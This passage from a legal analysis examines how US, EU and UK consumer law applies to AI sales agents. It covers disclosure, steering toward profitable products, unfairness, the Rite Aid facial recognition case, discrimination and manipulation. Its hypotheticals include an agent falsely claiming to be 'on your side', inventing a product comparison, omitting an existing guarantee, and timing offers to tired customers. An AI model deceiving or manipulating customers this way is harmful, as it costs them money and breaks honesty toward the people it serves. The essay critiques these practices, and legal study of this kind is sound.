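American rules on sales calls depend instead on consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

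Suppose a customer abandons a $950 machine at the checkout and the retailer's agent phones an hour later to offer it for $850. The retailer needed the customer's consent before the agent called, and the FCC's rules require that consent in writing for sales calls. An electronic signature is enough. The agent must also identify the business at the start of the call. Opening with "I'm an AI assistant" doesn't make up for missing consent. The consent rule covers only calls that the business makes, so it doesn't apply when the customer phones the shop and the agent answers.

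Consumers can sue over these calls for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, so retailers face a much more immediate risk than under Section 5. However, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations, so a retailer could challenge the requirement of written consent and perhaps the ruling on AI voices.

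### Whether disclosure costs sales

Sellers may have a strong reason not to tell customers they are dealing with a machine. In a field experiment that Luo, Tong and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using either human staff or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient staff and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed what it was.

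This is very good evidence that the omission was material, at least for those calls. The effect would probably be much smaller today, because the experiment predates the general use of chatbots. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not significantly reduce their persuasive effect. But those participants were reading short arguments and were not asked to buy anything.

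A retailer could answer the question for its own shop by showing the label to half of its customers. If that half bought less than the other, the retailer would know what disclosure costs and have evidence that the disclosed fact matters to customers.

### Whom the agent works for

A customer who opens a chat on a retailer's own website will normally assume that the assistant works for the retailer, so the assistant conceals nothing by not saying so. Similarly, under Article 7 of the UCPD, failing to identify the commercial purpose of a practice is a misleading omission only if the purpose isn't already apparent from the context.

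The agent's connection to the retailer is less apparent if the retailer puts the same agent on a separate site called Laundry Advisor, where it asks about household size and water hardness and always recommends that retailer's stock. Customers are likely to give independent advice more weight than a sales pitch, so the connection is material. The site could also fall under number 22 on the UCPD's list of banned practices, which covers a trader that falsely creates the impression that it isn't acting for business purposes.

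Even when the context makes clear that an agent works for the seller, what the agent says can mislead customers about this. An agent instructed to sell as far above $720 as possible might write, "I'm on your side here, so tell me the most you can spend." Customers who know they are in a shop may still answer honestly, and the agent can then hold out for that amount. The agent has made a false statement about whose interests it is pursuing, rather than just failing to disclose them.

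Marketplaces and comparison services need to disclose more, because customers use them to choose between sellers. The CMA gives the example of a comparison service whose AI agent asks for a customer's preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should prominently disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

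In the EU, Article 7(4a) of the UCPD treats the main ranking criteria as material information wherever consumers can search for products from different traders. The directive defines ranking broadly enough to include a recommendation in a chat. Number 11a on its list of banned practices prohibits search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher position. If a manufacturer pays a marketplace $60 for each sale and the marketplace's assistant recommends that manufacturer's machine first because of this, the marketplace has to disclose the payment. A page of search results has room for a "sponsored" label on each item, but a chat reply may name only one machine, so the disclosure probably has to appear in the recommendation or right beside it.

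American law reaches much the same result through the general ban on deception. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, and note that the FTC has long taken this view of search engines that don't clearly label sponsored results. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, made this concession while opposing a much broader theory about what AI companies must disclose.

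### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

That theory appears in the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026. The statement concerns companies that market AI systems and secretly steer their output.

Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving users' problems, and the FTC reads this marketing as an express or implied promise of the best output that technology and resources allow. It reasons that consumers therefore expect a system to aim at accuracy and at the objective they give it. If the company designs the system to pursue another objective without telling them, they are likely to be misled. The FTC regards this as material because it affects what people do with the product, so all three elements of deception are present.

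The company can avoid liability by disclosing the other objective. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The law firm also notes that hallucinations, the false outputs that result from the technology's limits, don't in themselves concern the FTC under this theory, although a company may still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur.

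The FTC's proposed policy covers more than political steering, although most of its examples are political. One is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a passage about steering outputs "toward unexpected objectives", which need not be ideological. The developer's motive does not matter either, and Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) reads the proposal as covering steering for commercial profit.

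The proposal is also meant to displace some state laws. An executive order of December 2025 required the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act in its announcement. The concern, as Arnold & Porter explain it, is that a developer that could be liable for discriminatory outcomes might reduce that risk by altering its model's outputs, which would then depart from what users expect. The FTC's position is that complying with state law does not excuse deceiving users, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

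### The objections

In their joint *Comments* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that there is no unsteered model to compare with. A language model trained only to predict text is of little practical use, so developers train it further on people's preferences about its answers, and every stage of that work involves choices. The groups also find it significant that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect. The marketing it quotes contains different promises from different companies, which suggests that consumers can choose between openly declared aims.

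The FTC's main statistic is that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace it to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations. People may skip the check because they are busy or don't much care about the answer. Sayyed (2026) similarly argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the figure may show that people rely on AI, but not what they think the developer trained it to do. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that hidden objectives can deceive consumers, but objects that the FTC applies the principle selectively, targeting "equity" while exempting undisclosed limits for cybersecurity.

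TechFreedom and the digital rights groups argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To judge whether a company has kept a promise of objectivity, the FTC would have to decide what is objective. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer about their ideology.

These objections are strong when a general chatbot describes a historical controversy, but much weaker when a sales agent pitches a washing machine. The pitch is commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less, and a court can decide whether the retailer ranked its washing machines by profit without taking a view on history or politics.

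The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that Congress has repeatedly declined to. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that a policy statement lacks the force of law. The FTC has also not identified any state law that requires deception. Sayyed makes the neatest argument, which is that if disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC says it does, a company can obey both laws by changing its outputs as Colorado requires and telling its users.

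The chatbot labelling laws in California, Utah and Maine should remain valid even if the FTC is right about Colorado. They require a seller to add a true statement, or penalise it for misleading people, and neither conflicts with a federal ban on deception.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final statement would only be the agency's reading of Section 5, and courts would still decide for themselves what the statute means.

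### A shop assistant that prefers the profitable machine

The harder commercial case is an ordinary retailer that steers customers towards its most profitable products. Suppose the retailer sells two machines that would suit a family of four. One costs the retailer $700 and sells for $950, a margin of $250. The other costs $730 and sells for $820, a margin of $90. The customer asks which is best, and the agent recommends the first because the retailer has told it to prefer higher margins. The customer pays $130 more than they needed to, and the retailer earns an extra $160.

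The FTC's proposal is addressed to companies that market AI systems, so it doesn't fit this washing machine retailer well. Arnold & Porter think the proposal would also create risk for businesses that adapt and deploy other companies' models. But even if the FTC applied the same reasoning to the retailer, it would still have to show that customers expect the agent to ignore the retailer's profits.

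Most people probably don't expect impartial advice from a shop. They know that a salesperson may earn commission, and that the products at eye level may be there because they make the most money. According to Sayyed, the FTC accepts that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that this will often match consumers' expectations. If customers already allow for the retailer's interest, the agent doesn't mislead them by not mentioning it. Similarly, the EU duty to disclose ranking criteria applies to searches across different traders, but not to a shop selling only its own stock.

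A reasonable counterargument is that many customers learned to use chatbots by asking general ones for information, and they may bring the same trust to a shop's assistant that looks and writes just like them. The proposal allows for this by asking for more prominent disclosure where a system departs from expectations users have formed elsewhere. The counterargument would be considerably stronger if a retailer advertised its agent as an "impartial expert". Without a survey of shoppers, it is hard to say how many misplace their trust in this way.

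The agent's statements about its recommendation are likely to matter more than its omissions. For example, the retailer's ranking program might pick the $950 machine for its margin and pass it to the language model with an instruction to explain why it suits this customer. The model writes, "I compared all our machines, and this is the best one for a family of four." No such comparison took place, so the reply misrepresents where the opinion came from. That is risky under the FTC's existing policy on deception, even if the machine is good.

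The retailer faces much less legal risk if the program first finds the machines that meet the customer's needs and then uses margin to choose between them. "This one would suit a family of four" is then true, and it is all the agent has claimed. The risk rises again if the agent silently ignores a condition the customer sets. Someone who asks for the cheapest suitable machine and is shown only the $950 model has been misled about a fact anyone can check. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to questions like this, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, and exclude subjective judgements. That limit seems sensible for shops too.

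A manufacturer's commission is more likely to surprise customers than the shop's own margin. Customers expect a retailer to favour its own profit, but they may take its choice between two brands as a judgement about quality. If one brand pays $60 for each sale the agent steers to it, and the agent says "our experts rate this one higher", the payment contradicts that claim. It is less certain whether merely failing to mention the payment would be deceptive, because manufacturers have long paid shops for good shelf positions without telling shoppers.

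The digital rights groups suggest requiring companies to disclose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. This would only partly work for a sales agent. Disclosure would reveal the instruction "prefer higher-margin machines", but it might also reveal the $720 floor price, which the retailer is entitled to keep private. And if the retailer had trained the agent on the conversations that earned the most, the preference for expensive machines would be in the model itself, and the published prompt might contain only instructions to be friendly and helpful. Customers would learn more from a short notice next to the recommendation, such as "We earn more on some machines, and that affects what I suggest".

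## Unfair practices that involve no false statement

A sales agent can cost customers money without telling them anything false. Suppose every machine the retailer sells comes with a two-year manufacturer's guarantee, and the agent offers each buyer a repair warranty that covers the same faults for the same two years for another $60. The agent describes the warranty accurately but never mentions the guarantee, and 8% of the year's 500,000 buyers accept. Those 40,000 people together spend $2.4 million on cover they already have.

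The FTC could try to treat the agent's silence as a deceptive omission, but it would have to show that the offer was likely to mislead customers about their existing cover. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and for those the FTC has to prove harm rather than a false belief.

### The American test for unfairness

By 1964 the FTC considered injury to consumers, conflict with public policy, and unethical conduct when deciding whether a practice was unfair. In a 1980 policy statement, it said that injury mattered most, and that it had never relied on unethical conduct alone and would not do so in future. Congress put a narrower test into the statute in 1994. Under the text published by GovInfo, the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.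 The FTC can consider public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

The FTC does not pursue trivial harm, and $60 is a modest loss, but under the agency's 1980 statement a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. McKeown (2010) repeated that principle for a federal appeals court in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*. The FTC would start from the $2.4 million total. The retailer might reply that the warranty includes something extra, such as collecting the machine from the customer's home. If that were worth $10 to each buyer, the total loss would fall to $2 million, which is still large.

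The retailer's best defence is that all 40,000 customers could have said no. The FTC normally expects people to compare the alternatives and does not try to second-guess individual purchases. It acts when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. Its examples include sellers withholding performance data that buyers need for a comparison, and a company that dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until they agreed to buy parts or services.

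Whether the warranty buyers could have avoided their loss depends on how easily they could have learned about the guarantee. Most could have avoided it if the product page mentions the guarantee beside the price, but if only a booklet inside the box mentions it, they would have had to think to ask about it before deciding whether to spend $60. The FTC recognises that some precautions, such as hiring an expert, are too expensive to be practical.

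The retailer could measure how much the missing information matters by testing a version of the agent that mentions the guarantee before offering the warranty. Suppose sales fall from 8% of buyers to 2%. About 10,000 people would apparently buy the warranty anyway, and the FTC would struggle to call their loss unavoidable. It would have a much stronger case for the other 30,000, who paid $1.8 million in total.

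Customers may also be able to avoid a loss by undoing it afterwards. In *Neovi*, the company argued that victims of fraudulent cheques could recover their money from their banks. Judge McKeown rejected this because some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals, and others had to spend time and money getting a refund. Someone with duplicate cover may discover it only when the machine breaks, if at all, so a 30-day right to cancel the warranty would not help much.

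The retailer's profit is not in itself a benefit to consumers or competition, but the retailer could argue that income from warranties lets it sell washing machines at lower prices. If it passed on all $2.4 million, each of the 500,000 buyers would save $4.80. The total saving would then equal the total loss, so it would not outweigh the injury. The real saving would also be smaller. If an insurer charged the retailer $10 for each warranty, for example, at most $2 million would be left to pass on.

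The retailer might instead argue that its agent benefits customers by giving half a million people instant answers. Gillis and colleagues would count only the benefits of the specific practice under challenge, because they warn that counting an AI system's overall efficiency would excuse a wide range of harmful practices. That seems right here, because the retailer could keep the agent and have it add one sentence about the guarantee. The FTC also considers the cost of a remedy, which would be almost nothing here because the agent already has the product data. The retailer would have a much stronger case if the existing cover came from customers' credit cards or home insurance, which customers can check and the retailer can't.

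For car dealers, the FTC tried to set a rule so that it would not have to argue these points case by case. Its final *Combating Auto Retail Scams Trade Regulation Rule* would have banned add-ons that give the buyer no benefit. The ban expressly covered products that duplicate a vehicle's warranty, according to VADA's *CARS Column* (2024), a newsletter item for Virginia dealers. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds in January 2025, before it took effect. VADA also notes that the FTC had pursued dealers over worthless add-ons for years before it wrote the rule. The FTC can still use the general test it relied on then.

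### Professional diligence and abusive practices

European law has a general standard that can prohibit a practice even if it is neither misleading nor aggressive. Under Article 5 of the UCPD, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith in that trade. Section 229 of the UK's 2024 Act contains a similar rule.

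A European authority could ask whether a competent, honest appliance retailer would sell people cover that its own records show they already have. It would not have to add up the warranty buyers' losses or weigh them against benefits. The retailer might answer that the average consumer was unaffected, since 92% of buyers turned the warranty down. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the average consumer is a legal benchmark, not a count of what most buyers did. Still, an American regulator would not have to answer it.

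In *Deroo-Blanquart v Sony* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that selling laptops only with pre-installed software was not in itself unfair. It pointed to what the buyer had been told, what consumers expected and whether the buyer could cancel. On that approach, a retailer that mentions the legal guarantee before offering the warranty runs little risk of acting unfairly. One that doesn't mention it may also break a more specific rule, because EU traders must remind customers of the guarantee before the contract is made.

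American consumer finance law also bans "abusive" practices. Gillis and colleagues explain that, under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. A practice is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them.

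| Standard | What makes a practice unlawful | Must the regulator prove actual or likely loss? | Is there a separate test of benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness (US, Section 5) | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid | Yes | Yes |
| Professional diligence (EU and UK) | Poor care that is likely to change the average consumer's decision | No | No |
| Abusiveness (US consumer finance) | Interference with understanding, or unreasonable advantage of weakness or reliance | No | No |

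Dodd-Frank would normally not cover the retailer's $60 warranty, but it could cover a lender whose loan is offered in the same chat. If the lender's agent promises to find the borrower a suitable loan and then adds payment insurance on which this borrower could never claim, it seems to be taking advantage of the borrower's reliance, even if it described the policy accurately. Early in the second Trump administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal enforcer, told its staff to stop investigative work, but state attorneys general can enforce the federal ban themselves.

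### Deploying an agent without testing it

Perhaps nobody at the retailer decided to leave out the guarantee. The retailer may have kept the versions of the agent that didn't mention it because they sold more warranties. A regulator could then argue that the unfair practice was deploying the agent without checking what it did. Errors are foreseeable when software talks to half a million people, and customers can't inspect the software. If the business could have found a costly error with an inexpensive test, no benefit offsets the customers' loss.

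*Neovi* gives this theory some support. The company ran a website called Qchex, which created cheques on users' instructions without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts. Over six years it froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the total value drawn through the site. The court rejected the company's argument that its users created the cheques. McKeown reasoned that, by the same logic, a publisher doesn't create books because an author supplies the words. Liability required neither deceit nor actual knowledge of the harm, and the court upheld a finding of "profound lack of diligence".

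Qchex had safeguards, but they didn't address the main risk. One verified a single bank account for each user, so the user could still draw on others. A retailer could make a similar mistake by checking every price its agent quotes but not whether the agent sells people things they don't need. But Qchex had received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that the company expected fraud from the start, so a retailer with a new agent and no complaints would have a much better defence.

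Orders based on this theory can also be thrown out for vagueness. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court noted that the FTC had listed security measures a medical laboratory failed to take, instead of alleging specific unfair acts. The court assumed, without deciding, that negligence could be an unfair practice, but it threw out the FTC's order for requiring a reasonable security programme without making clear what the company had to do. An order about a sales agent would therefore need to specify the required tests, as the FTC did in its case against Rite Aid.

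### The Rite Aid case

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's (2023) complaint, cameras captured customers' faces and software compared them with a database of at least tens of thousands of people. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most database entries carried an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave, and to call the police if they refused. Employees generally couldn't see the match's confidence score.

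Thousands of these matches were wrong. One person's entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days, across over 130 stores. An image uploaded in the Bronx led to more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly all around Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Employees at another store called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

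The FTC's main charge alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by using the system without reasonable precautions. This charge did not depend on anything the company had told its customers. Rite Aid had not considered the risk of false matches, including higher error rates for some groups, or tested the system's accuracy before using it. It used poor photographs, trained employees badly and had no way to track false matches. An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

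Rite Aid had bought the technology from two vendors. The first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed accuracy, and Rite Aid had not asked either vendor for test results. The FTC presented this as part of Rite Aid's failure to test.

The alleged injuries included humiliation, missed purchases of medicine and the risk of wrongful arrest. The FTC had said in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but this complaint also alleged more tangible harms. Customers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal. The complaint gives much less detail about the system's benefits. It states that they did not outweigh the harm but does not estimate how much shoplifting the system prevented.

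Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms derived from them. It must test any other biometric surveillance system under realistic conditions before using it, and at least once a year afterwards. The tests must measure the error rate and any significant differences by race, sex, age or disability. If Rite Aid lacks scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, it must stop using the system.

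The commissioners approved the case 3–0, according to the FTC. The settlement also resolved a separate charge that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order on data security. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide whether failing to test an AI system is unfair.

### From facial recognition to sales talk

Substantial injury is easier to show in the warranty case than in Rite Aid. Customers lose money, which is what the FTC usually means by the term, and the retailer's sales records show how much each customer paid.

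Showing that customers couldn't avoid the harm is harder. A customer in a chat can ask a question, refuse the warranty or leave, whereas a pharmacy shopper can't opt out of hidden cameras. The FTC would have to explain what stopped customers from choosing freely. It could do so if the agent had information about the guarantee that they lacked. Pressure might be another obstacle, but it raises separate questions.

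Sales talk also lacks an obvious error rate. A facial match is either right or wrong, but there may be no correct answer to whether a customer should buy the $950 machine. The theory therefore works best for failures that a retailer can define and count in testing, such as when the agent sells duplicate cover, recommends a machine that doesn't fit or ignores a customer's stated budget.

For the warranty, a retailer might run 2,000 test conversations with customers who already have the guarantee and record how many of them buy. If running and reviewing each conversation cost $10, the test would cost $20,000, less than 1% of what customers lost. The retailer would have to repeat the test after changing the agent's instructions or model, because the old results might no longer apply. A retailer that did all this and still missed an unusual error would have a good defense against a charge of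 unfairness. A UK court might also use the CMA's advice to test and review agents when deciding what professional diligence requires, though the advice isn't binding.

The current FTC seems unlikely to bring a case based only on poor testing, because it has retreated from cases about what AI products can do. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no apparent new cases of this kind. But the FTC has not abandoned unfairness claims altogether. Skadden reports that when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, it said that those who use AI to break the law should be held accountable. A retailer that uses an agent on its own customers fits that description better than a company like Rytr, whose writing tool someone else might misuse.

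A case based on the $2.4 million therefore has better prospects than one based on the missing test reports, though the missing reports could still be useful evidence. State attorneys general may be more willing to try the broader theory. Every state has a law similar to Section 5, and McKeown notes that states commonly look to federal authority when interpreting these laws. But many of the laws have gaps. According to Gillis and colleagues, 21 states exempt insurance companies, which could matter if an insurer rather than the retailer sells the warranty.

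### Using unfairness against discrimination

An agent might sell duplicate warranties more often to some groups than to others. Suppose 100,000 of the retailer's customers write in a second language. The agent sells the warranty to 16% of them and to 6% of everyone else, which again makes 40,000 sales. The agent hasn't refused to serve anyone, but the customers writing in a second language lose much more on average.

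*Algorithmic UDAP* (short for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices") argues that consumer protection law can reach this kind of harm. The usual American approach to discriminatory lending algorithms is disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. The lender can defend the rule as a business necessity, but loses if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate test and can lead to different results. In their view, consumers can't reasonably avoid discrimination, because they can't change their race and often can't see how an algorithm treats them.

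They illustrated the difference with simulations of lending. For each of three public datasets, they trained between 250 and 464 models to predict income, credit risk or mortgage approval. They then compared each model's accuracy with the gap between groups in favourable predictions. For disparate impact, they assumed that a fairer model was an acceptable alternative if it lost no more than a fixed amount of accuracy, up to two percentage points. For unfairness, they used a trade-off:

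accuracy lost ≤ *c* × reduction in the gap between groups

Losing one point of accuracy is justified only if the gap shrinks by at least four points when *c* is 0.25, or by at least one point when *c* is 1.

Different models passed the two tests. In the German credit data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. That loss exceeded the disparate impact limit but could be justified under the unfairness test. In the census data, one model narrowed the racial gap by 0.75 points while losing less than one point of accuracy. It passed a lenient disparate impact test but failed the unfairness test under every trade-off.

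The argument also covers chatbots. Disparate impact cases usually concern who gets a loan or at what price, but a chatbot can harm people just by giving them bad information. Gillis and colleagues suggest that if a chatbot misleads members of a protected group more often than others, the difference could be discriminatory and also deceptive or abusive.

Critics object that Congress did not write the FTC Act as an anti-discrimination law. The FTC first used its unfairness power against discrimination in a 2022 case against Passport, a car dealer group. Commissioner Noah Phillips dissented, noting that the Act's text contains no disparate impact doctrine. The CFPB revised its examination manual to apply its own unfairness power to discrimination, but a federal court vacated the revision in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

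The choice of *c* is an even more serious problem. The statute does not set it, and changing it can make the same model acceptable or unacceptable. A regulator that chose a high value because discrimination is especially wrong might be relying mainly on public policy, which the statute forbids. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have not settled how to make the trade-off, and present their version as one possible reading.

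Their treatment of benefits is also open to challenge, because in the simulations they count only predictive accuracy and leave out lower prices and wider access to credit. As they argue, counting too much would make the test ineffective, but the statute refers to benefits to consumers or competition without limiting them to accuracy. A lender could reasonably argue that cheaper loans should count.

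These objections are much weaker against the warranty case. The FTC could show that 40,000 people paid for cover they already had, without giving any weight to equality between groups. The difference between 16% and 6% would then be evidence of how the loss happened. It might show, for instance, that customers writing in a second language were less likely to find the guarantee on the product page, which made them less able to avoid paying twice.

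## Manipulation and pressure in conversation

A sales agent can explain a warranty correctly, mention the free guarantee and still sell the warranty to someone who doesn't want it, by asking often enough or at the right moment. That customer has all the important information and believes nothing false. European and British law regulate pressure itself. American law has no general rule on pressure, so the FTC has to show that it was deceptive or unfair.

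Suppose the customer with the broken washing machine opens the retailer's chat at eleven at night. The agent praises the $950 machine, mentions the broken one, and then offers a $60 repair warranty for the year after the manufacturer's guarantee runs out. The customer refuses three times. The agent offers the warranty again when the customer's replies have become short and full of typing errors, because the retailer's data suggest that tired customers are more likely to agree.

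### Four kinds of influence

Lawyers and philosophers draw the lines between kinds of influence in different places, but four rough definitions cover most sales talk:

- Persuasion gives people reasons or appeals that they can judge for themselves and reject.
- Manipulation changes a decision by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement, such as a bias or a mood, usually without their noticing.
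- Undue influence exploits a position of power to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- Coercion uses force or threats to leave someone without an acceptable alternative.

The definition of undue influence follows Article 2 of the UCPD, which does not define manipulation or coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as essentially hidden influence. This suggests a rough test, which is whether a tactic would still work if the agent explained it to the customer. An agent can say "I recommend this machine because it's quiet" without weakening the recommendation, but saying "I'm asking now because you seem too tired to argue" would probably lose the sale. The test doesn't work for nagging, which customers notice and sometimes give in to anyway.

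Praising the machine is persuasion, as long as the praise is honest. The customer can read reviews, look at other machines or ignore it.

An AI agent that mentions a customer's broken washing machine could be persuading or manipulating them. Saying "Yours has broken, so you may want the one we can deliver tomorrow" gives the customer a relevant reason to choose that machine. Describing the growing pile of dirty laundry every time they hesitate adds no information and works mainly by making them anxious.

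Repeating the warranty offer after three refusals is pressure, but the retailer has little power over a shopper who can close the chat. It has more power if the customer has come to cancel a delivery and the agent won't process the cancellation until the customer answers the offer. That is much closer to undue influence, because the retailer controls something the customer needs. Threatening to keep the customer's deposit unless they buy the warranty would be coercion.

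Timing an offer for when the customer is tired is the clearest case of manipulation, because the tactic works only if the customer's judgement is weaker than usual. The agent may have learned this timing from sales tests, without any instruction to target tired customers.

### When pressure becomes aggressive under EU law

Under Article 8 of the UCPD, a practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 9 lists the factors a court must consider, including timing, persistence, abusive language, obstacles to cancelling a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Section 228 of the UK's 2024 Act contains a similar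 rule on aggressive practices.

The EU's Court of Justice set a fairly high bar for finding a sales practice aggressive in *Orange Polska* (2019). A telephone company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts, and the customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier was there. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself. Undue influence requires pressure that amounts to "forced conditioning of the consumer's will". A courier might exert such pressure by warning that anyone who delayed would get worse terms.

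On this approach, praising the machine is plainly lawful, and mentioning the broken one probably is too, because a broken washing machine would rarely be grave enough to impair anyone's judgement. A funeral director's agent talking to someone whose husband died that morning would face a much greater legal risk, because bereavement can impair judgement. It is also arguable whether the retailer "knows" about the broken machine if the only trace of it is a search in a log that no employee has read.

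The repeated offer is more likely to break the law, because Article 9 mentions persistence. Number 26 on the directive's list of banned practices also covers persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email "or other remote media". In a 2021 case about advertisements that looked like emails in users' inboxes, the Court held that solicitations must be sufficiently frequent and regular to count as persistent. A retailer would argue that its customer opened the chat and wanted to hear about washing machines. That argument is much stronger for the first warranty offer than for the fourth, and the retailer has very little defence if the agent keeps emailing the offer after the chat ends.

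The main difficulty with the offer timed to fatigue is whether the retailer has a position of power. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports a broad view. It gives the example of a trader that detects a teenager's vulnerable mood and uses this to time targeted advertisements. Knowing when someone is weakest gives a trader a kind of power over them, even if they owe the trader nothing and can leave at any time. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and a judge who followed *Orange Polska* closely might require more active pressure.

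An authority would also need some evidence that the timing affects decisions. Suppose that 11% of customers accept the warranty when they seem tired, compared with 6% of other customers. The difference could arise because people who stay in a chat until midnight are keener to buy. A more informative test would include only customers who seem tired, and randomly offer the warranty to half of them at once and to the others by email the next morning. If 11% accept at once and 7% in the morning, fatigue may explain part of the gap, though some people will have ignored the email.

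### *Compass Banca* and the average consumer

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice made it harder for a retailer to argue that the average consumer, being reasonably observant and circumspect, would not buy a warranty just because they are sleepy. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive and fined the lender €4.7 million. The Italian court hearing the appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the rational decision-maker of classical economics or a person with limited rationality.

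The Court of Justice kept the benchmark of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but accepted that cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) can impair even that person's decisions. For example, people may assume that two products go together because someone presented them together.

The Court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together was not automatically aggressive, or even unfair. An authority has to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour in the actual circumstances. Evidence that people in general make worse decisions when tired would therefore help a case against the washing-machine retailer, but the authority would also need evidence of what the retailer's agent did.

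The remedy in *Compass Banca* may matter as much as the definition. Once an authority has found an unfair practice, it can order a reasonable gap between signing the loan and signing the insurance, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. The Italian authority had wanted a seven-day gap. For a $60 warranty, it might be enough to require the agent to stop selling after the second refusal and leave a link the customer can use later.

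### The AI Act's bans and the threshold of significant harm

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned companies from supplying or using AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

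The harm requirement excludes most retail sales, because a $60 loss is hard to call significant harm to one person. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group, so an authority might try to add up many customers' losses, as the FTC can under Section 5. The text does not settle whether many small losses amount to significant harm to a group. Adding up losses would be harder under Article 5(1)(b), which mentions only harm to a person.

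Fatigue doesn't fit Article 5(1)(b), because it isn't a disability or a social or economic situation. But if a lender's agent works out that a customer is behind with the rent and talks them into a $15,000 loan they can't repay, the customer's economic situation is the vulnerability, and the debt could easily be significant harm.

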